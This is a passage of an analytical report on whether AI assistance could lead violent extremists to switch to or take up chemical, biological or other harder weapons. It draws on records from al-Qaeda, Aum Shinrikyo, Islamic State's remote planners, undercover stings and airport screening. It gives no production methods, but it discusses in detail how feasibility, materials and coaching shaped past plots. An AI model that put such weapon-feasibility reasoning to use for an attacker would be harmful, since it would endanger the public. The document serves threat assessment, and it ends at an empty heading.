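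Attackers who want to kill many people may also have good reason to keep using guns. Between the September 11, 2001 attacks and the end of the study, 23 public mass shootings in the United States killed eight or more victims, while no bombing or hijacking there did, despite dozens of attempts. Lankford and Silver suggest that shootings may have become more attractive to extremists because they are much more likely to succeed.

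### Unwilling or unable

Few difficult attacks appear in the records, which may be because attackers don't want to carry them out or because they can't. The difference matters a great deal for estimating the effect of AI assistance. Suppose that two of 1,000 violent groups attempt a CBRN attack, and that only lack of skill stops any others who want to. The number of further attempts that AI could enable by supplying that skill would then depend on how many of the other 998 groups want to make one.

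| | Few groups want to | Many groups want to |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that want to carry out a CBRN attack | 4 | 200 |
| Groups that attempt one without AI | 2 | 2 |
| Groups that lack the skill | 2 | 198 |
| Total attempts if AI gives half of those groups the skill | 3 | 101 |

Before AI, the incident record would be identical in both cases. After AI, one more group would attempt an attack in the first case and 99 more would in the second. The example covers only unblocking, so it leaves out groups that would switch to a CBRN weapon only once it looked feasible. Records of plots would also omit these groups, because they never began one.

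Some attackers who could manage a harder attack may also avoid it for practical reasons. Security consultant Bruce Braes says in Security Management's *Logged On and Lonely* (2026) that attackers have realised simple weapons are less risky and less likely to get them detected beforehand. Technical advice would not change these attackers' choices unless it also made the harder attack safer for them or less likely to be detected.

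Plots that never led to an attack help to separate the explanations, because they show what some people wanted but did not achieve. *Breaking taboos* cites START data on 517 cases of CBRN pursuit from 1990 to 2017, of which 224 involved use of a weapon. According to NDU Press (2018), the US National Defense University's publisher, many of the 517 are thought to have been attempts at attacks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction, but no non-state group has clearly achieved one. So at least some groups seem to have wanted to do much more than they could.

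But these cases are few compared with the tens of thousands of conventional attacks in the same period, which suggests that most attackers had no such ambition. The number of known plots also depends on how hard the authorities look for them. Binder found that changes in the number of CBRN plots that stopped short of an attack appear to match changes in enforcement. Someone who considered a chemical attack but gave up without telling anyone would probably not appear in the data.

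The 32 abandoned CBRN plots come closest to showing attackers choosing between weapons. In 12 of them, the plotters switched to conventional plots, so they had not lost interest in violence, but the data don't show why they switched. The 32 are only about a tenth of the 309 recorded cases that did not lead to an attack, and they may not resemble the rest.

Europol gives a more direct reason for jihadists in the EU. In 2025 they continued to discuss complex attacks, but a lack of operational experience or suitable contacts limited their ambitions. If that is correct, AI could help some of them overcome those limits. But Europol gives no figure for how many jihadists discussed such attacks, or how many seriously intended to carry them out. AI might also be better at supplying information than at replacing practical experience or a trusted contact who can obtain materials.

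In the START review, Binder concludes that the vast majority of ideologically motivated CBRN actors, including those who carried out attacks, had low technical ability or experience. This fits the view that lack of skill keeps attacks crude. It also shows that lack of skill doesn't stop everyone from trying, so attackers who choose guns and knives may have other reasons for doing so.

Evidence on attackers' skill is incomplete. START's database of individual CBRN actors, which includes criminals as well as ideological attackers, lists 541 people, but the education of 393 is unknown. Of the other 148, 105 had at least some university education. University education does not necessarily mean skill with weapons, and journalists may be more likely to report an attacker's education when it is unusual. With so much missing, it is hard to say how many of these people would have gone further with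 better technical help.

Binder identifies 12 individuals whose CBRN attacks each killed at least five people, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. No ideological attacker acting alone is known to have carried out an attack on this scale. Since some criminals evidently did so without advanced training, lack of ability does not fully explain why such attacks are rare, although some of the criminals may have had access to materials that most terrorists lack. These death tolls are far below those in the worst scenarios that AI developers consider, which may require much more expertise.

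Well-resourced groups offer another test, since a lack of money, people or time should limit them less. Binder notes that insurgents often have more resources than terrorist groups and a more stable base. At least 122 of the 284 CBRN attacks in START's database took place amid an active insurgency, and insurgents' use of chemical weapons has become more sophisticated over the past 40 years. So some groups do take up harder weapons as they become more capable. But insurgents also carry out many conventional attacks, so their share of CBRN attacks doesn't show that they prefer these weapons.

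Insurgents have shown little interest in biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond early exploration. Binder attributes this to their limited technical resources, but says they may also have judged the weapons not worth the effort. The records don't show whether these groups were unable or unwilling to go further. *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a comparison of al-Qaeda and Islamic State, proposes that a group's use of CBRN weapons depends on its leaders' decisions, its access to materials and its technical capability. AI advice could improve technical capability without changing the other two factors.

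Binder recommends research on weapon choice and more detailed studies of particular plots. START compiled its databases entirely from public sources and did not interview anyone involved. Interviews with imprisoned or released attackers could reveal which weapons they considered but rejected, and why, though Binder warns that such work would be expensive and raise ethical problems.

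## Groups that sought chemical and biological weapons

A few groups that tried to make chemical or biological weapons left evidence of their reasons, including private messages, court testimony and interviews with former members. This evidence can help show whether a group wanted such weapons before it thought it could make them, or became interested because they seemed within reach. AI help would mainly make it easier for the first kind of group to pursue an existing aim, but it could lead the second kind to take up weapons they had not previously wanted.

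### Al-Qaeda and its enemies' warnings

On April 15, 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to Muhammad Atef, the head of its military committee, about biological weapons. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduced the message in a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Zawahiri, who had been reading a book on the subject, wrote that despite the extreme danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". Its enemies, he explained, kept voicing concern that such weapons were simple to make from easily available materials. He also thought they were as destructive as nuclear weapons and very hard to defend against. He advised looking for a specialist, and a programme began the following month.

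This is the clearest recorded case of perceived feasibility creating interest in a weapon. Zawahiri was privately explaining his reasons to a colleague with whom he was about to start a programme, not writing propaganda or looking back years later. The message was on a computer that a Wall Street Journal reporter bought in Kabul after the US invasion. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the newspaper paid a looter $1,100 for it, and US officials confirmed that the files were authentic.

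*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk of drawing attention to a particularly potent idea, even one that is already public. There are many ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for an effective one, and a warning can shorten the search. If defenders talk mostly about viruses, for example, an attacker may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives.

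The warnings Zawahiri described do not fully fit Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information, because they were only partly true. Biological weapons can be extremely destructive, but al-Qaeda did not find them simple to make. In Gaver's terms, the claim that they were easy to make created a false affordance. A chatbot could also create an attention hazard by mentioning a weapon that an attacker had not considered.

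Zawahiri did not name the officials he had in mind. Pita and Gunaratna suggest William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest to a nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Both explanations could be right, since the Tokyo attack may have alarmed American officials, whose warnings then reached Zawahiri. Richard Clarke (1999), in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism*, wrote from the White House that the attack was one of two events that had drawn the US government's attention to chemical and biological threats.

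### What al-Qaeda already wanted

Al-Qaeda was interested in other unconventional weapons long before 1999. *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* (Wesley, 2005) cites a defector's testimony that the group tried to buy uranium in Sudan for $1.5 million in late 1993 or early 1994. Rueben Dass, in *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, dates its interest in chemical weapons to the early 1990s as well. In 1998 Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. The American warnings may have introduced Zawahiri to biological weapons, but al-Qaeda already wanted weapons far more destructive than conventional bombs.

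The warnings did not make al-Qaeda willing to kill large numbers of people either. It had bombed two US embassies in Africa the year before the message, so the message is not evidence of escalation. At most, it shows that a group with large ambitions took up another weapon because it seemed easy to make.

Al-Qaeda's leaders did not all want to use the weapons they were seeking. Wesley relies on a manuscript, attributed to a member of the group's governing council, that describes an early debate. The leaders wanted a nuclear weapon mainly to deter the United States, and they disagreed about how governments, sympathisers and their own members would react to an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. They planned to acquire the weapons first and decide later whether to use them. Wesley thinks their reservations faded as the biological programme advanced. He infers this from the weapons the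 group chose to develop, but accepts that it may still have wanted them as a deterrent. If he is right, greater capability may have weakened the group's restraint.

Al-Qaeda also budgeted only $2,000 to $4,000 for the programme that followed Zawahiri's message, a tiny fraction of the price discussed for the uranium. The figure may not include the work on anthrax, which Dass treats as a separate project under Zawahiri's personal control. But the Pakistani microbiologist who ran that project also complained about a lack of money. Zawahiri, unhappy with the results, dismissed him in 2000 and brought in Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army officer with a bachelor's degree.

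Al-Qaeda's deadliest attack, on September 11, 2001, used hijacked aircraft. The group pursued its biological programme in addition to conventional attacks. A large organisation can try a difficult weapon while preparing something more reliable. Someone acting alone usually has to choose, so the belief that a weapon is easy might change that person's plans more than an organisation's.

### Whether al-Qaeda was unable or was stopped

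*Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) argues that al-Qaeda has wanted these weapons for decades and that the United States and its allies, rather than a lack of technical capability, prevented it from using them. After 2001 they dismantled laboratories, disrupted plots and killed technical staff.

Dass attributes the failure mainly to a lack of technical capability and difficulty getting materials. The anthrax project supports his explanation, at least for the period before the invasion. Zawahiri had dismissed the first scientist for poor results more than a year before American forces arrived, and Harmouch herself writes that Sufaat had not produced a usable weapon by then. But the invasion cut Sufaat's work short, so nobody can know whether he would have succeeded.

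If al-Qaeda lacked expertise, AI might have helped it a good deal. If counterterrorism was the main obstacle, better technical advice would have mattered less, although a group with fewer specialists would also have been harder for intelligence services to find. In either case, AI would not have solved every problem, because al-Qaeda tried to recruit Pakistani and Indonesian scientists partly for their access to materials, according to Pita and Gunaratna. When Sufaat tried to restart the project in Indonesia after the invasion, the scientist he approached refused to cooperate.

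More recent texts suggest that beliefs about feasibility still influence al-Qaeda's plans. Abu Muhammad al-Masri, a former deputy to Zawahiri, wrote in a book released in 2022 that weapons of mass destruction would be within reach in a few years. He urged jihadist groups to pay for research and place skilled young people in leading universities. Harmouch cites the book as evidence of an old ambition, but al-Masri also used the prospect of success to argue for greater effort.

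Public statements like this are weaker evidence than Zawahiri's private message. Aimen Dean, a member of al-Qaeda's weapons programme who became a British agent, said the group had deliberately spread a rumour that it possessed nuclear warheads. Harmouch writes that al-Qaeda publications have discussed using AI for tactical gain, but she does not know how far the group has used it.

### Aum Shinrikyo's changes of weapon

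Aum Shinrikyo's leaders wanted weapons of mass destruction before the cult could make them. *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) describes the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, as having an almost fetishistic attraction to such weapons. The cult also had unusual resources, with tens of thousands of followers, scientists it had recruited and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, according to figures the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen gives in CTC Sentinel (2026).

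Aum experimented with several biological agents between 1990 and 1995, but its attempts to use them failed. It also made sarin, a nerve agent, and used it in attacks in 1994 and 1995. The Tokyo subway attack killed 12 or 13 people, depending on the source, and injured more than 1,000. Harmouch says the cult turned to chemical weapons after its biological programme failed. The switch may have been less complete, because Ackerman and Jacome date the last biological experiments to 1995, after the first sarin attack.

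Researchers know an unusual amount about the decisions of the cult Aum Shinrikyo because they interviewed people involved. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) examines how the cult developed chemical and biological weapons. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the study drew on extensive interviews with important members, some of them in prison or on death row. Former members may misremember or try to justify what they did, but their accounts include failed projects that an incident database would miss.

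Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible to Aum Shinrikyo than biological ones. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying biology required a "hands-on feel", while trained chemists could rely more on written instructions. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a 2014 paper on synthetic biology, cites other scholars who think practical skill matters in every branch of science. If Danzig is right, a chatbot that supplied only written knowledge might not have solved Aum's main problem with biological weapons.

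Aum's failures seem to have influenced which weapon it used without reducing the harm it wanted to do. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult. An attacker who compared the odds of success, as in the worked example earlier, might have given up on biological weapons much sooner. Perhaps Asahara valued the weapons so highly that poor odds hardly mattered, or perhaps he kept overestimating the odds. Either way, a group like Aum doesn't need encouragement from AI to try, so AI would matter mainly if it made the attempts more likely to succeed.

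However, few groups resemble Aum. It was wealthy, apocalyptic and led by a man fascinated by these weapons. Its persistence is a poor guide to how someone without that fascination would respond to failure, or to reading in a chatbot's answer that a difficult attack had become easy.

### Islamic State's chemical weapons

Islamic State inherited its interest in chemical weapons from its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, which set off a series of bombs containing chlorine from late 2006 to mid-2007. A former CIA officer who led operations against the network told Bergen that the deaths came from the explosions, not the chlorine. According to Ackerman and Jacome, in 2014 Islamic State revived its predecessors' plan for a formal chemical weapons programme, when it began to compete for territory and could seize, buy or make military equipment.

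Islamic State therefore wanted such weapons before it held territory, and its new resources allowed it to act on that ambition. It used chlorine devices dozens of times against the Iraqi military and Syrian Kurdish forces, and produced mustard gas between 2015 and 2017. But these weapons were crude, and the mustard gas was much weaker than the kind armies used in the First World War. Bergen points out that the group had about 30,000 fighters, recruited some 40,000 people from around the Muslim world and at its height controlled a population larger than New York City's. Its territory and money removed some obstacles to building a weapon of mass destruction, but not enough of them.

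Ackerman and Jacome describe Islamic State's use of these chemicals in Syria as tactical. Its forces used them in battle alongside other weapons, so the programme provides little evidence about whether an attacker planning to stab or run over civilians would switch to chemicals. It isn't clear evidence of escalation either, since the group was already killing large numbers of people by conventional means.

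Islamic State was more successful with ordinary technology. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a 2026 paper by Clara Broekaert and Clarke on Islamic State and AI, describes how the group improved vehicle bombs through trial and error and adapted commercial drones to drop explosives. The vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had died. AI might help a group keep some of its engineers' knowledge after they die, though probably not what they learned by building and testing.

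Broekaert and Clarke define innovation as a change in how a group works, which needn't make it more violent or more efficient. They find that supporters of Islamic State often try a new technology before the organisation approves it. Supporters began making propaganda images with AI in about 2023. In June 2025 a magazine from the group's Afghan branch called AI a personal religious duty. The branch soon retracted this, but the magazine continued to encourage readers to use AI.

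Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI has so far mostly extended what the group and its supporters already did. It speeds up propaganda and translation, and supporters have discussed using it for explosives, drones and cyberattacks. They found more talk of such attacks than evidence that anyone had the technical skill to carry them out, but they looked only at the public channels on the group's main chat server. They expect chatbots to take over some of the work of the operatives who coach attackers remotely. They classify a mass-casualty CBRN attack planned with AI as a "Gray Swan", an unlikely but foreseeable event with severe consequences.

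Supporters seem to use AI mostly to make it easier to do what they already want to do, and Broekaert and Clarke expect this to continue. But they also think terrorists will experiment with any technology that raises the chances of a mass-casualty attack. These early discussions can't show how supporters would respond to a model that made such an attack look feasible, because the participants may never have had access to one.

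### Bergen on hype and a possible dystopian future

Bergen argues in *CTC Sentinel* that governments have repeatedly exaggerated the threat of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, but that AI and synthetic biology may now make it real.

His history of hype centres on the period after September 11. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in October 2001, and officials feared that foreign terrorists had sent them. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher working for the US government. Fear that Iraq might give such weapons to al-Qaeda contributed to the 2003 invasion, although Iraq no longer had them. Over the next two decades, terrorists used only crude chemical weapons, and several plots involving the poison ricin failed.

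The 2014 paper *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* counts the belief that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks as one of the field's "myths". It quotes President George W. Bush, who said after the anthrax letters that terrorists possessed biological weapons and were willing to use them. The paper argues that policymakers had paid little attention to who the attackers might be and what they wanted.

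Like Lankford and Silver, Bergen gives a reason for attackers to keep using guns. In 2016 a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as Ivins had killed with anthrax.

Bergen bases the dystopian half of his argument on technical progress and the people who might exploit it. In August 2026 Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, which they then made. The viruses were not pathogens, and Bergen notes that such work still requires special laboratories. But he thinks terrorists will likely be able to create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not, and he points out that many are well educated. He and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university and all the masterminds had degrees.

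Those educated attackers used bombs and aircraft. They may have lacked the skills that biological weapons require, since engineering was their most common subject. But their record suggests that technical ability doesn't by itself lead people to choose unconventional weapons. This is consistent with Bergen's comparison of guns and anthrax. The second half of his argument is therefore mainly about what terrorists will be able to do. His examples of terrorists using AI, such as Boko Haram members planning attacks and designing explosives, did not involve weapons of mass destruction.

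Bergen takes the current warnings more seriously than the earlier ones because they come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. These leaders may well be better informed, but their warnings can still draw attackers to these weapons. Zawahiri became interested in biological weapons because his enemies kept saying they were easy to make, and someone today could draw the same lesson from repeated statements that AI has made them easier to make. Staying silent might not solve the problem either, since clumsy attempts to hide an idea can make it seem more valuable, as Bostrom also warns.

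### Substitution or unblocking

| Case | What the group wanted beforehand | What changed | Effect the history supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda, 1999 | Mass casualties and a nuclear deterrent | It came to believe biological weapons were easy to make | Limited substitution: it took up a new weapon but kept its old ones |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–95 | Weapons of mass destruction | Its biological attempts failed while sarin proved more feasible | Some substitution between unconventional weapons; potential for unblocking |
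| Islamic State, 2014–17 | Chemical weapons, like its predecessor | It gained territory, money and equipment | Partial unblocking |
| Islamic State supporters using AI since 2023 | Propaganda and attacks for the group | Chatbots and image generators became available | Neither so far; mostly better execution |

None of these cases is good evidence of escalation. They are not evidence of entry either, because all the groups were already violent or preparing for violence. Al-Qaeda's is the only case with a document showing that a belief about feasibility came before interest in a particular weapon.

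The three organisations are also a biased sample. Researchers study their weapons programmes because the groups had ambitions that most violent groups lack, so it is unsurprising that ambition often came first. Like the records of plots, the sample leaves out groups that would take up such weapons only if doing so became much easier. These histories are therefore better evidence that unblocking can happen than that substitution is rare.

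## Earlier changes in what attackers could do

Airport screening made hijacking harder in the 1970s, and the internet later gave many people access to weapons manuals. Islamic State coached recruits by text message, and undercover agents have offered suspects weapons that they could not have got themselves. These changes are rough natural experiments because researchers can study what attackers chose after their options changed. But nobody assigned attackers to these conditions at random, and each change only partly resembles AI assistance.

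### Airport screening

The figures in Newman and Clarke's police manual covered only hijackings and bombings of aircraft, so they could not show whether hijackers had turned to attacks on the ground. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied a wider range of attacks by transnational terrorists, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. They combined vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each kind from recent numbers of every kind, with a test of whether the numbers shifted when a policy such as airport screening began.

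Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but Enders and Sandler (1993) found that kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers hold hostages in a building) rose. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, had also found an increase in other kinds of hostage-taking. International agreements against terrorism had no discernible effect.

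According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced the hijackings one for one. At that rate, preventing hijackings would leave the total number of attacks about the same.

This is compatible with the fall in aircraft bombings that Newman and Clarke reported, since a kidnapping, unlike a bombing, provides hostages to bargain with. Many attackers may therefore have changed their method but kept their purpose, although that doesn't explain the rise in assassinations.

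Later reviewers are more confident about the fall in hijackings than about the substitution. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, lists airport screening as "Promising" for reducing hijackings. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada also found that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but reported displacement into other terrorist attacks only as a possibility. The review found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counterterrorism strategy. Enders and Sandler's data also combine many groups, so the groups that gave up hijacking may not be the ones that took up kidnapping.

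Screening made one kind of attack harder, whereas AI might make another kind easier. A hijacker who can't get past a metal detector has to change plans or give up, but someone with a workable plan for a stabbing can ignore a new option. The worked example earlier leaves out this difference, because its attacker simply compares the two plans and could switch in response to either change. Screening was also visible to everyone, while people have to ask a chatbot to learn what it could help them do. The hijackers' alternatives were already within terrorists' abilities, so the data provide little evidence on whether attackers would take up a weapon that had previously been too difficult.

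### Manuals on the internet

Online manuals are more like chatbots, since both provide knowledge but not materials or an accomplice. Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, disputed the common view that terrorists could use manuals to train for attacks without a camp or practical experience. He distinguished *techne*, the abstract technical knowledge that a manual can convey, from *mētis*, the practical knowledge that comes from experience. If he is right, a manual may make a weapon look feasible to people who still can't make it.

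GNET's *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (2022) reports that attackers and plotters who had been radicalised online were almost eight times more likely to fail than to succeed. People who had fought abroad were no more successful than others overall, but those who had trained for more than a year succeeded more often. These figures are only indirect evidence about manuals, because people radicalised online may have learned about weapons elsewhere. They were also less likely to plot in groups, so they had less help.

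Evidence is mixed on whether attackers who read instructions online chose more difficult weapons. Stenersen and Nesser (2014) reviewed 122 incidents between 1994 and 2013 in *The modus operandi of jihadi terrorists in Europe* and found that the weapons became more diverse. The internet spread during the same period and may have contributed, but changes in the groups involved and their preferred targets may have too.

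In Australia, attackers' methods became simpler. *How did the Islamic State's rise reshape jihadist plots inside Australia?* (Zammit, 2019) compares plots before and after September 2014, when Islamic State called for attacks around the world. The later plots were more numerous but involved smaller groups, who usually relied on knives and guns rather than explosives. They were less likely to include people who had trained abroad and more likely to include women and children. They were more likely to hurt someone, and had killed five people by the end of 2018. The increase in plots is better evidence that new people became attackers than that existing attackers changed their methods, because simple methods may have allowed more people to take part. But Islamic State's propaganda could have drawn more people in even without technical instructions.

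Readers' choices also depend on which weapons the manuals cover. Reed and Ingram (2017), in *Exploring the Role of Instructional Material in AQAP's Inspire and ISIS' Rumiyah*, examined the instructions in *Inspire*, a magazine from al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, and *Rumiyah*, an Islamic State magazine. Zammit (2020), in *Operation Silves*, reports that neither *Rumiyah* nor *Dabiq*, another Islamic State magazine, gave instructions for chemical weapons. Readers who used ordinary weapons may simply have been following the magazines' advice, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done with good instructions for a more difficult weapon.

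Unlike a magazine, a chatbot lets the user choose the weapon and ask what went wrong. It could therefore help with some practical problems that a manual doesn't anticipate, although the user would still have to do the work.

### Islamic State's remote planners

Islamic State's "virtual planners" could also answer questions. From about 2014, they used messaging apps to recruit people in other countries and guide their attacks. *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (Cragin and Weil, 2018) describes them as providing technical expertise and picking the target. But *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Meleagrou-Hitchens and Hughes, 2017) found that they more often encouraged recruits and offered suggestions. The planners were in contact with the plotters in at least eight of 38 Islamic State-inspired plots and attacks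 in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017.

Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning*, counted 57 virtually directed plots between 2014 and 2020, of which 89% failed. Most of the about six that succeeded involved simple methods such as knives and vehicles. Cragin and Weil found that remotely planned plots were less likely to kill anyone than plots that people had started on their own.

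A high failure rate might mean that planners persuaded recruits to attempt attacks that were too difficult. *By Order of the Islamic State* (Olde, 2018), a master's thesis at Leiden University, found some evidence of this in Western Europe, where plotters in closer contact with Islamic State preferred more complex attacks but were less successful. However, *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal, 2016) found that although more terrorists were receiving instructions online, Islamic State's tactics in Europe remained similar to al-Qaeda's.

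The Australian cases fit Olde's result. Zammit counts up to 24 jihadist plots in Australia between September 2014 and April 2020, five of them with remote planners. The plots generally did not involve bombs. The four main exceptions he names include two of the five plots with a planner and two of the 19 or fewer without one. These numbers are very small, and planners may have saved ambitious plans for recruits who seemed capable of them.

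An attack on a train near Würzburg, Germany, in July 2016 left an unusually clear record of what the recruit had planned beforehand. In messages published by Worldcrunch, the attacker told his Islamic State contact that he had knives and an axe ready. The contact suggested using a car instead, saying it would do much more damage. The attacker replied that he couldn't drive, that learning would take time and that he wanted to go to paradise that night. He kept to the axe and seriously wounded five people, according to DW. The contact's advice, which called for both substitution and escalation, changed neither the weapon nor the scale of the attack.

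Another attacker ignored advice about his target later that month. Mohammad Daleel took a bomb to a music festival in Ansbach, also in Germany, but found security at the entrance. The South China Morning Post reported that when he asked his contact what to do, the contact told him to find a way through or walk confidently past the guards. He turned away and set off the bomb nearby. Security evidently influenced his choice of target more than his contact did.

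The 2017 Sydney plots were far more ambitious, and the ambition seems to have come from the planners in Syria. Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat supported Islamic State, but they are not known to have planned an attack before January 2017, when their brother Tarek contacted them from Syria. Tarek was working with a man whom Danish journalists later identified as Basil Hassan, an engineer particularly interested in attacking aircraft. The two men in Syria started the plots and sent the brothers instructions for bombing an airliner, making explosives and releasing a poisonous gas.

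According to court records, which add to START's account, the brothers had worked on several plans at once. After the failure at the airport, Khaled first went back to trying to make explosives. Hassan then told him to postpone that work and prioritize the gas, so Hassan made the final choice of weapon.

The case also lets us compare advice alone with advice plus materials. The planners posted a nearly complete bomb to Australia and guided Khaled through the remaining steps, and the brothers got a working device to the airport. When Khaled had to make explosives from instructions, he gave up because it seemed too difficult and dangerous. He later prepared the chemicals for the gas incorrectly. The recruits and planners were the same throughout, so the posted bomb probably explains much of the difference in results. Even with that bomb, the attack might have failed, since police later found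 that airport security detected a replica every time.

Nobody has found evidence that the brothers were already planning a simpler attack. The case therefore looks more like entry by new attackers than substitution of one attack for another, although people so committed to Islamic State might eventually have attacked without being asked. The request also came from a family member they trusted, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of the technical help.

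In Cologne, a Tunisian supporter of Islamic State who had remote help did make the main ingredient of an unusual weapon, the poison ricin. German police then arrested the man, Sief Allah H., in June 2018, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2020, according to IACSP's *German Ricin Bomb Plot Conviction Highlights Non-Conventional Terror Threats*. German authorities said that one suspected Islamic State contact had advised him on making ricin and another had sent him information about explosives. He had probably also followed an online video.

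Producing a mass-casualty weapon would have been much harder than producing ricin. But the case is an exception to the idea that people can't do much with remote instructions. It is less clear whether those instructions changed his plans. He had twice tried to travel to Syria in the autumn of 2017, probably to join Islamic State, and German authorities date his contact with its supporters or members to the same period. The public accounts don't establish who first proposed ricin, or whether he had previously considered a simpler attack in Germany.

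Islamic State's planners might have become more effective with more time. Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, argue that violent groups often fail when they first adopt a technology and then improve. The planners began putting plotters in touch with one another, sending them money and arranging for local sympathisers to supply weapons, which suggests they had found advice alone inadequate. Military losses and the deaths of several planners then cut this process short.

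A chatbot could do some of this technical coaching, and in *Terrorist Groups Looking to AI to Enhance Propaganda and Recruitment Efforts* (2024), the Soufan Center expects generative AI to make such advice more efficient. But Islamic State's planners looked for recruits, urged them to attack and often wanted more deaths than the recruits could cause. An ordinary chatbot only responds to requests and has no organisation that could deliver a bomb. The planners' influence is therefore uncertain evidence of what someone would do after getting technical answers from AI.

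### Undercover operations

In *Islamic State's Virtually Planned Terror Plots*, Zammit removed a 2016 plot from his count after a court revealed that the Australian plotter's two overseas contacts, who had appeared to be remote planners, were undercover police officers.

Undercover operations can separate perceived feasibility from the real chance of success. If an agent offers a suspect a fake bomb, the suspect may believe the attack will succeed even though it can't. An ideal experiment would make this offer to some people and not to otherwise similar people, without encouraging either group to attack. Real operations differ greatly from this because agents choose whom to approach and often help create the plan.

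Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk's *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (2015) looked for signs that the US government had drawn defendants into crimes. According to BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis*, 317 of the 580 cases studied involved an informant or undercover agent, and most of the 317 showed signs of entrapment. In a separate count of 158 people charged after FBI stings, the journalist Trevor Aaronson found that 49 had joined plots instigated by someone working for the FBI.

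These figures suggest that agents often influenced whether there was a plot. They are less informative about substitution, because a sign of entrapment doesn't show that the defendant previously preferred another weapon. Comparing the weapons in stings with those in unaided plots would also be misleading, since an agent may have chosen the weapon and the time of the arrest. Not all stings involve a weapon that the defendant couldn't otherwise have obtained. In a 2015 case in Rochester, New York, informants gave a man $40 to buy a machete and other supplies.

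The case of James Cromitie shows how hard it can be to separate an offer from the pressure that comes with it. Norris, in *Estimating the prevalence of entrapment in post-9/11 terrorism cases*, quotes the trial judge, who called Cromitie "incapable of committing an act of terrorism on his own". She thought the government had turned his fantasies into a plot. If she was right, his case was one of entry, and possibly escalation. But somebody else had also organised the plot and encouraged him to join, so technical feasibility was only part of what changed for him.

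In other stings, agents repeatedly pressed reluctant people to take part and offered some of them hundreds of thousands of dollars. Norris (2019) cites a report in which Human Rights Watch accused the FBI of sometimes inventing a target's willingness to act. If someone accepts a weapon after being pressed or offered money, the weapon's availability alone can't explain the decision.

If agents choose suspects who already talk about violence, the results may also exaggerate how readily an ordinary person would accept a weapon. But violent talk is weak evidence of a plan. Aziz (2023), who compiled a database of 646 federal terrorism-related cases against Muslims, writes that prosecutors have used defendants' earlier social media posts to show willingness even when an informant or agent developed and led the plot. People who refuse an agent's offer may never face charges, so court records can't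 show what proportion of suspects accept.

Convictions don't show who had the original idea either. *Accounting for the (Almost Complete) Failure of the Entrapment Defense* (2019), which draws on 37 interviews and court decisions, examines why entrapment claims, including some compelling ones, have nearly always failed in post-9/11 terrorism cases. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk propose that courts consider how likely the defendant was to commit an offence without government prompting. To identify people who became attackers because of AI, researchers would similarly need to assess how likely they were to attempt an attack without it.

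### Advice, materials and pressure

Airport screening provides the best evidence of substitution, at least between attacks that terrorists could already carry out. The evidence that people with simple plans switch to much harder weapons is weaker. In Würzburg, where the attacker's earlier plan is known, he rejected a deadlier alternative. The Sydney and Cologne plotters attempted harder attacks, but there is no record that either had abandoned a simpler one.

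People who attempted something harder usually had more than advice. The Khayat brothers received a nearly complete bomb and instructions from a trusted relative, and people in stings often received weapons, money and encouragement. The man in the Cologne case obtained his own materials, so his case is the closest to advice alone, but he too was in contact with people who appear to have shared his cause. AI that only answers technical questions might therefore change fewer people's plans than a human planner or undercover agent would.

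This conclusion depends partly on how poor the earlier advice was. Some of the planners' recruits failed because they could not follow instructions or correct their mistakes, and better help might have prevented some of those failures. Better help would have made less difference to the attacker in Würzburg, who did not want to wait to learn to drive.

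## Attackers known to have used chatbots

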